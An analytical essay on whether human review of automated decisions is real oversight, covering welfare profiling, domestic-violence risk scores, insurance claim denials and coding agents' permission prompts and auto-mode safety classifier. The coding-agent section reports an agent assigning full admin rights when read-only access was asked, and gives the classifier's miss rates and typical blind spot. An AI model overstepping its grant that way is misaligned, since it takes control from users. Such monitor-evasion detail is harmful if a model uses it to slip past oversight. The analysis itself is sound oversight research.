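Changing a profile was more trouble than accepting it. The counsellor had to type a justification, and the software logged the change after displaying a warning that it would. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned their decision. Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, and interviews that December averaged 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took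 four minutes or less.

In its training materials, the ministry told counsellors that they could change a profile if a person's attitude and answers didn't seem to match. This guidance was more useful to a counsellor who suspected someone of gaming the system than to one who thought the person was honest and the score was wrong.

The 0.58% also understates how much counsellors influenced the result. The system calculated each profile from 24 answers. It took eight from existing records, and counsellors entered the other sixteen by choosing from lists that the unemployed person couldn't see. The lists left out some common answers, such as homelessness, which wasn't among the 22 reasons for struggling to find work. One counsellor chose "too much competition" when she thought a homeless person's only problem was the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person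 ended up in the third profile, whatever the score.

The counsellor's choices could decide the profile, but they didn't count as overrides. They weren't much of a safeguard either, because the unemployed person had no chance to correct them. The counsellor then reviewed a profile calculated partly from her own guesses.

Confidence in the system does not easily explain the low rate of changes. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office also found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The system ended on constitutional grounds. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have chosen the data, and the government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

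Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that earlier research on oversight concentrated on reviewers' cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances. The Polish records support this. Even a counsellor with no automation bias would have had only a few minutes per person and a form to fill in whenever she disagreed.

### Domestic violence scores in Spain

In most of Spain, when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer answers 35 questions about the case in a system called VioGén. The system adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. Women at the lowest levels mainly get follow-up calls, while those at the highest can get round-the-clock protection.

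Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers kept the system's score in 95% of cases, a figure from a 2014 study. Officials gave about the same figure a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Their round number may just repeat the old one. Eticas also writes in one place that 95% of *officers* left the score alone. This is a different claim, because officers who each change one score in twenty may all be using their judgment, whereas most may not be if 95% of them never change a score.

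Officers could raise a score but not lower it, so the other 5% must all be increases. The rule is a reasonable precaution, since leaving a woman in danger is much worse than protecting her unnecessarily. But it also kept officers from correcting false alarms, which take up patrols that another woman may need.

An officer who raises a VioGén score is also asking for more police protection, which is scarce. The system's developers set the boundaries between risk levels partly so that the number of women at each level would match the protection police could provide. In some places, one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

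By 2024, VioGén had classified 83% of Spain's 92,000 active cases as negligible or low risk. The interior ministry's figures show that 8% of women classified as negligible risk and 14% of those classified as low risk reported further harm. In judicial reports published between 2010 and 2022, The Times also found risk scores for 98 women who were later killed by a current or former partner. VioGén had classified 55 of them as negligible or low risk. The ministry objected that some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner.

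Those two levels contained 56% of the women killed but a larger share of all cases, so the scores distinguished to some extent between women in more and less danger. The figures cover different years, so they don't give a precise ratio. An officer who accepted nearly every score would usually have been right but would sometimes have made a fatal mistake.

Lobna Hemid went to the police in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her at low risk, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The police had noted in a report that she was tired during the interview and wanted to go home. Her neighbours told the Times that they had heard her screams but that the police never interviewed them.

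The officer who reviews a VioGén score usually works from the same interview that produced it. The review can improve on the score only if the officer knows something the questionnaire missed, such as what the neighbours heard.

Judges provide a second check, but they may rely on the risk score from the officials who assessed the case first. In 2016 a judge denied Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible risk score and her husband's lack of a criminal history. He killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the danger adequately and to protect her.

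The ministry still defends VioGén, saying that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% to about 15% of cases since 2007. In mid-2024 the interior minister said he had "absolute confidence" in the system. Even if VioGén caused the whole drop, that would be evidence that the scores and the protection based on them work, not that officers are good at noticing when a score is wrong.

### Insurance refusals in 1.2 seconds

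Many US states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum reported on these reviews at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

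Cigna's doctors used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compared the diagnosis code on a bill with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted as grounds to pay for that test or treatment. If the codes didn't match, the claim went to a doctor for refusal. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these refusals in batches, without opening the patients' files. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

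Cigna (2023) blamed "media misrepresentations" for the criticism. In a longer statement, Cigna says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, applies after treatment and so does not deny anyone care, and does not make most patients pay more when it leads to a refused claim. It also says 94% of claims that go through PxDx are paid automatically.

This is consistent with ProPublica's figures. If the remaining 6% came to 300,000 claims in two months, about 5 million claims went through PxDx in that time. The high approval rate reflects the software's work, and the 1.2 seconds applies only to doctors' review of claims the software had already picked out for refusal.

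The accounts conflict over what the doctors did. Cigna says its medical directors review claims whose codes don't match. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the process, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims. Cigna called it "incorrect" that its doctors could refuse claims without examining them, but didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers.

A patient who appeals may eventually get a proper review. ProPublica followed a physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test, which found a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although one could hardly have been documented without a test. An independent reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test. But Cigna had estimated in an internal document that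 only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal, so appeals would leave most mistakes uncorrected.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a federal court in California allowed part of the case to continue. The patients' insurance plan required a medical director to decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' control over PxDx was enough. Judge Dale Drozd rejected the view that the plan allowed an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (quoted in Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

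A judge normally assumes at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. Drozd also dismissed some claims by three of the plaintiffs, after Cigna produced evidence that PxDx wasn't the reason it had refused them. Courthouse News reports that he dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits too, because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

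In its formal answer in May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The word shouldn't matter much, because an insurer that promises a doctor will decide can break that promise with a spreadsheet as easily as with AI.

Patients are suing UnitedHealth, another large insurer, over nH Predict, software that estimates how long patients will need care after they leave hospital. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let their contract claims proceed because the company's documents made a similar promise, that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth says that these staff do make the decisions and that the software only informs them.

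### Why a low override rate isn't proof of rubber-stamping

If a system is right in 99 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer would override it once, and someone who approved everything without reading would never override it. A manager who knew only that both had agreed with the system at least 99% of the time could not tell them apart. The 95% agreement in Spain would be ideal if VioGén underestimated the danger in exactly 5% of cases and officers raised exactly those scores.

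*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) discusses a tool that police in Durham, England, used to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers could decide for themselves but frequently followed the prediction, which EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias. EDPS doesn't say how often the predictions were wrong, and only wrong predictions can reveal whether officers were following the tool blindly or because its advice was good.

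A reviewer who changes many results isn't necessarily a good one. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment often overrode the better AI and, by Collins's estimate, made its results worse.

Other evidence can help to distinguish these possibilities. In Poland, the short interviews and the job centres' low opinion of the system make it implausible that counsellors accepted over 99% of the profiles because they had checked them and agreed. At Cigna, the review time alone is enough to rule this out, because nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. This doesn't show that the refusals were wrong, since many of the claims may not have met Cigna's published conditions for payment. The patients' complaint is partly that the contract promised them a doctor's judgment and they didn't get it.

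### When disagreeing costs more than agreeing

The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend what officials should do about people who face immigration enforcement. In 2024 the campaign group Privacy International published internal documents about the tool, which it had obtained through freedom of information requests. Officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but they don't have to give a reason for accepting one. The Home Office says that an official reviews every recommendation.

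Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day and doubts ten of them. If each rejection requires a written explanation that takes four minutes, rejecting all ten would take her 40 minutes, while accepting them would take a few clicks. She will probably still reject the two that are clearly wrong. Whether she rejects the other eight will depend on how busy she is. Her manager will also find it easier to question her rejections than her careless acceptances, because only the rejections come with written reasons.

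Requiring officials to explain why they overrule the tool discourages them from doing so on a whim or out of prejudice, and it helps developers learn what the tool gets wrong. But officials don't have to explain why they accept a recommendation. The Home Office could ask for a brief reason in both cases, though officials might soon paste the same sentence into every acceptance. It could also ask them to justify a random sample of acceptances, which would take less time and be harder to do mechanically.

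Polish counsellors had a similar rule, plus a log and an on-screen warning. In Spain, a shortage of officers discouraged reviewers from raising a score. Time pressure can also discourage disagreement, even without a rule about overrides. PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance in the US, carries an account of Cigna's internal dashboards from early 2022, which listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance and four and a half for a decision about hospital discharge. A doctor who worked there recalled colleagues telling her that they couldn't do these cases well in four minutes.

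ProPublica reports that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. Opening a file would have lowered that number, whatever the doctor decided. Cigna says that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims, but an employer can discourage careful review without wanting any particular decision.

### Making the company show what its reviewers did

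Uber drivers took the company to court in Amsterdam after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud, which in practice meant dismissal. Uber's software had flagged the drivers, but the company said that employees in a specialist team had then investigated and made the decisions, so the protections for solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR didn't apply. A district court accepted this argument in 2021.

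On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that Uber hadn't shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber hadn't adequately explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers about the suspicions before Uber deactivated their accounts. The court ordered Uber to give drivers information about how it had reached the decisions.

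Once the drivers had challenged the decisions, Uber had to explain what its employees contributed, and its explanation was inadequate. The drivers didn't have to prove that the employees had failed to read their files, which they could hardly have done. This partly answers Laux and Ruschemeier's worry that outsiders can almost never prove whether a human made a decision. But it depends on someone going to court, and the drivers waited years for the judgment.

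The same day, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in automated decisions. These scores can affect a driver's income even if the driver is not dismissed, so a rule that required human review only of dismissals would not cover them.

Cigna's refusal letters carried the names of real doctors, and Uber could point to a real team, but neither fact shows what the reviewer looked at or whether they could have reached another conclusion. A note of a conversation with the driver would be better evidence, particularly if it included the driver's explanation and Uber's reasons for rejecting it.

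### Australia removes the human step

Staff at Australia's welfare agency used to investigate when a person's declared income didn't match the tax office's records. They could ask an employer for payslips before claiming that the person owed money. In 2015 the government began piloting a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that largely automated this work. If the person didn't supply other evidence, software spread their annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the average.

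Averaging fails for anyone whose income is uneven. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits, though she had truthfully declared no income. To prove otherwise, she would have to find payslips that could be several years old.

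The government claimed money from hundreds of thousands of people in this way. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after accepting in a court case that a debt calculated only from averages wasn't lawful. It later settled a class action. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

A human in the loop would not necessarily have prevented these debts, because an official who saw only the average and clicked "approve" would have produced the same ones. The government had removed the people who collected payslips, and so had lost the evidence that could show the calculation was wrong.

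### Call screeners who noticed wrong scores

One record from child welfare is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of suspected child abuse and neglect to investigate, and a tool gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores, so the screeners were unknowingly taking something like a seeded-error test.

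De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied the result in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores the screeners saw and the decisions they made. Screeners still made some errors, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to go against it.

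The fault was an accident, so the researchers couldn't control which cases it affected. They could still learn more from it than from an override rate, because they knew which scores were wrong. It also happened during ordinary work, so the screeners had no reason to be unusually alert.

The screeners had heard or read what the caller said about the child, and they could look at the family's records. If the score seemed far too low for what the caller described, they had a reason to doubt it. The other reviewers had less to work with or were less able to use it:

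| Reviewer | Information besides the system's result | Time | Cost of disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish counsellor | An interview, conducted largely to fill in the system's form | Four minutes or less in 69% of interviews in 2015 | Written justification, a logged change and possible trouble with supervisors |
| Spanish police officer | The victim's account, plus witnesses and documents if the officer pursues them | Varies; some officers have more than 100 victims | Uses scarce protection; lowering a score is impossible |
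| Cigna doctor | The patient's file, which former doctors said they didn't open | 1.2 seconds on average in two months of 2022 | Much slower than signing a batch |
| Allegheny call screener | The caller's allegations and the family's records | No comparable figure | A supervisor's approval for some decisions |

In Allegheny, disagreeing with the algorithm was also harder than agreeing, yet screeners still corrected errors. Having to ask a supervisor may even help if the supervisor is available and takes the objection seriously, because the screener then shares responsibility for the decision. Fear of a supervisor's criticism, which AlgorithmWatch describes in Poland, discourages people from correcting errors.

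Independent information seems the most important difference, though four cases that differ in so many ways can't establish this. The Spanish officers fit this explanation less well, because they could in principle learn as much about a case as the call screeners did. But the call screeners got their information while answering the phone, whereas the officers had to find some of theirs themselves, with twenty new cases arriving every day in the province of Seville alone.

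## Software agents and the approval of each action

Coding agents leave a much fuller record of human review than benefits offices or insurers do, because the software can log each request for permission, the user's answer and what the user did next. Most of the public figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells the coding agent it is studying, Claude Code.

### How an agent asks

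An agent works through tool calls, each of which might read or change a file, run a command or fetch a web page. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes Claude Code's original default, under which the agent had to stop before changing a file or running a command so that the user could approve or reject the action. This could mean dozens of approvals in a day.

Suppose a programmer at the imaginary benefits office asks an agent to stop the income calculation from counting duplicate wage entries. The agent edits the calculation and runs some tests, and she approves each command. It then proposes a command that would delete the duplicates from the live payment database, in a request that looks much like the thirty harmless ones she has approved since lunch. She asked only for a change to the calculation, and she may be unable to undo the deletion.

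Users can cut down the number of requests. They can click "don't ask again", write a rule that always allows a certain kind of command, or change the mode for a whole session. Anthropic's documentation lists several modes, of which these four matter most here:

| Mode | What happens before the agent acts |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user approves each file change and command, except those the user's own rules allow |
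| Accept edits | Changes to files go ahead, but the user still approves most other commands |
| Auto | Routine actions go ahead, and a second AI model checks the rest and blocks those it judges dangerous |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything goes ahead unchecked |

A user can also write rules that forbid an action, and these rules apply in every mode, including bypass. The command that turns on bypass mode contains the word "dangerously", and Anthropic considers the mode unsafe in most situations.

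### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used two sources. Claude Code provided complete sessions from a single product. The public API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude, covered thousands of customers, but the researchers could examine only isolated tool calls from it.

Claude Code users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

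Users interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, in one turn in 11 rather than one in 20. Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval with monitoring, while The Decoder, a technology news site, concludes that they "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the figures. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). An interruption therefore shows that someone was paying attention, but it usually doesn't show that they prevented harm.

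Experience may not cause the whole change either. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. It adds that part of the rise in auto-approval may come from users who change the default settings to give Claude more independence once they know what it can do. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who stopped after ten.

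Long turns are also harder to watch, because someone who starts a 45-minute turn will probably do something else while it runs. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before declining somewhat.

### A human in the loop for 73% of tool calls

The researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API and had Claude classify each one from its context, including the conversation so far. Based on these classifications, 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. About 8,000 of the calls, or 0.8%, appeared to be irreversible actions.

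"In some way" covers much more than approval before the action takes effect. When the researchers checked the classifier's work, its findings of no human involvement were nearly always correct, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. A conversation can contain a person's message because the agent is moderating that message, for example. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. But Anthropic also acknowledges that a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it, and that would make the true figure higher. The 73% is best taken as a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

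The sample also counts tool calls rather than agents, so a coding agent that edits files 200 times has 200 chances to be included, while an agent that sends a single refund has one. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests, and the data came from only one AI company.

Human involvement was also lower for complex work. Claude identified human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so a person is most likely to be absent when the work is hardest to check afterwards.

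### Approval fatigue

People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, a pattern Anthropic and others call approval fatigue. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March post, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

Most of these commands are probably harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic compares their approval rate with how users respond to Claude's plans for whole tasks, which they reject 39% of the time. Plans appear less often and describe the work in ordinary language, so users can see whether it is what they wanted. Users may reject a plan just to ask for a change, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes. But it shows that the people who approve nearly every command still care what the agent does.

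The 97% figure covers only the prompts that users had left on, and many users had already removed prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Sixty-two percent had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

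Anthropic used a seeded-error test to find out whether people notice a dangerous command. It paid a research vendor to recruit 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the command, since only the text had changed.

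The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers rejected the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session, and about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue can explain the drop in the detection rate from 17% to 5%, but not why about 83% of the testers who saw the command early missed it. The drop may also reflect differences between testers, because each saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the beginning.

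The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer doing her own work. Some may have reasonably assumed that nothing there could do damage. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. The company that makes the automated check ran the comparison. Also, software may recognise "clearly dangerous" commands more easily than a deletion that is dangerous only because the user didn't ask for it. The catch rate in real offices probably isn't 13.6%, but real users could be four times as good as the testers and still catch far fewer of these commands than the automated check.

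The testers rejected six of the 116 commands that the check let through, or about 5%. Using both the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

### How the automated check works

Auto mode lets the agent read and search files without a check. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. Other actions, including most commands, go to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each one. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries something safer or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to asking the user for approval.

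The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that persuasive reasoning can't influence the verdict. The classifier checks whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the action because it went well beyond the request.

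It works in two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. In March, Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
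| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes the tool much less annoying by reducing wrong blocks from 85 to 4 in every 1,000 harmless actions, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic could have chosen a stricter check that interrupted people more often, though some of them would presumably have switched it off.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier might treat that as permission to overwrite the project's history. In the March post, the company warned that auto mode would arguably leave someone who carefully approves every action worse off, and that it is not a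 "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure."

By August, Anthropic had also reported on sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded them and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own mode, the percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the share of each mode's sessions that it flagged. If it had flagged, for example, 1% of all manual sessions and 3% of all auto sessions, the rates of serious harm would have been about 6 and 7 per 10,000 sessions, slightly favouring manual approval.

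Anthropic also paid outside companies to attack the system. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, helped find weaknesses, after which the classifier's miss rate on simulated attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude in auto mode succeeded. Attempts against the same models in bypass mode, which lacks these safeguards, succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so nearly all of the resistance in that test came from the models rather than the check.

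In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. He notes that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on attacks. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### From an option to the default

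Auto mode was optional when it appeared in March 2026, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reports that an administrator had to approve it before a team could use it. Anthropic later made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, a change that Hall's *PSA* (2026) confirms took effect on 14 August. Users who had chosen another default might see a single prompt asking whether to switch. Auto mode stayed optional at first for large organisations and people who use Claude Code through cloud providers, though Anthropic planned to change that within about a month.

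Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also has a commercial interest in agents working unattended for longer, and it reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more proposed code changes.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions instead of the user approving each one. Anthropic would email administrators at large organisations before the change reached them.

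The published safety data covers only Claude Code, as the announcement acknowledges. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and they can usually restore an earlier version. A person who lets an app handle email or documents may have no such test and no earlier version to restore. In February, Anthropic had warned that its findings about experienced users might not carry over to fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

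### What supervising an agent involves

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They found four kinds of oversight work: developers set limits and write standing instructions before a task, plan the task with the agent, sometimes watch it run, and review the result. Much of this work happens before the agent has done anything a person could approve.

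The developers rarely watched the agent work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of experienced users who monitor and step in. However, the developers gave their agents small tasks, which left little to watch, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) later surveyed 203 developers and found that 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. People may also describe themselves as more watchful in a questionnaire than in an hour-long interview about how they work.

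The developers interviewed used shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the changes, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had read every line and "they looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of material rather than laziness. Some developers were stricter with important software, and one read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked.

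Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu and colleagues asked how often developers approved seven types of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% did so, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Knowing of incidents evidently doesn't make people careful, though heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

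These answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent all developers. Approving a familiar command at a glance can also be sensible. But only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did, so most would struggle to find out later what they had approved.

Developers don't seem to want to approve every action. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a proposal for adjustable oversight of coding agents, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom. In two-thirds of the answers, developers asked for more reliable agents, and in 59% they asked for firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo mistakes.

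### The argument over step-by-step approval

In its February study, Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and that this doesn't require a person to approve every action. It advises lawmakers against mandating such approval, which it expects to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, but the figures at least suggest that people can intervene less without getting worse results.

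*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, argues that the way companies now design agents gradually makes the person who is supposed to intervene less able to do so. The user has to pursue her own goal while supervising an agent that produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them. As she does less of the work herself, she knows less about the state of the project and gets less practice at the skills she would need to correct the agent. This leaves her least prepared for the rare failures in which her intervention matters most. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983.

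The paper also warns of a potential feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent. A tired user approves whatever reads smoothly, so training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make the next user even less careful. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it is still working. Their evidence that people lose the necessary skills is weaker. Much of it comes from other kinds of automation and from users' own accounts, and studies of doctors who worked with and without AI have produced conflicting results.

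Both sides think that constant requests for approval lead people to approve carelessly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi even recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgment, limits on what an agent may do without asking, and batch review of related actions. But they want these measures to support a human reviewer whom the employer also keeps alert through breaks, rotation, regular work without AI, and planted errors. A reviewer who misses the planted errors would be given a rest or retraining. They concede that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance.

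They disagree about whether users who no longer approve each action can still step in when it matters. Anthropic's experiment doesn't settle this. It tested people who were clicking through prompts, and is good evidence that the prompts gave little protection. It didn't test whether someone supervising an agent in auto mode would notice a dangerous command that the classifier missed, and the classifier misses 11% of them. The interruption rate doesn't settle it either, because nobody knows how many uninterrupted turns needed an interruption. Anthropic has a strong case against requiring approval of every action, but much less evidence that users can intervene when they need to.

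### Does an automated check count as human oversight?

The answer depends on what the organisation promised. If the benefits office promised that a person approves everything its agents do, using auto mode breaks that promise, even if the classifier judges actions better than any programmer. The agent keeps working after the programmer goes home, so by Baum and Laux's test she is at most on the loop.

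Auto mode probably prevents damage better than the prompts did, at least for coding and for users who approve almost everything. It also preserves some of the user's authority, because the check compares each action with what she asked for, applies her rules about what is forbidden, and returns the decision to her when it keeps blocking the agent. But a model now interprets what she meant, and its typical mistake is to wrongly conclude that she authorized an action.

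Anthropic lists "keeping humans in control" first among its principles for agents. A programmer using a coding agent in auto mode has some control because she chose the tool, set the task and can switch modes. The cleaner whose wages are in the payment database can do none of these things. Human approval was supposed to protect the cleaner too, and the programmer's settings and trust in the classifier don't amount to the cleaner's consent.

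Some companies have moved human review to the end of the work. According to Anthropic, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and they return finished code changes by morning for people to review. A person can still reject the code before anyone uses it, but the review may not reveal everything the agent did to produce it. If the benefits office's agent deleted payment records overnight, the programmer who read its code the next morning could find a correct calculation and no trace of the deletion, unless the office kept a log of the agent's actions and somebody read it.

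## Human judgment in military targeting

An officer who approves a bad strike can't reverse it the way a programmer with a backup can reverse a bad deletion. Most Americans polled by Morning Consult wanted a human to make every decision to strike, but US policy doesn't require that.

The US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

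The directive's definitions, quoted in DefenseScoop (2023), show how this differs from a human in the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, as when a pilot fires a homing missile at one aircraft. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone activates it. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning that a person can override them, but they don't wait for approval. The directive allows all of these.

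Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a strip of sea for an hour and attack any ship with a certain radar signal. She has chosen the place, time and type of target, but nobody approves the particular ship the weapon hits. The Arms Control Association points out that neither version of the directive explains the word "appropriate", so it is hard to say whether her judgment met that standard.

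The directive also has a narrow scope. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that it binds only the Defense Department, so it doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. Software that recommends which people to bomb is probably excluded if a person then orders the strike, even though the software may have more influence than any missile over who is killed.

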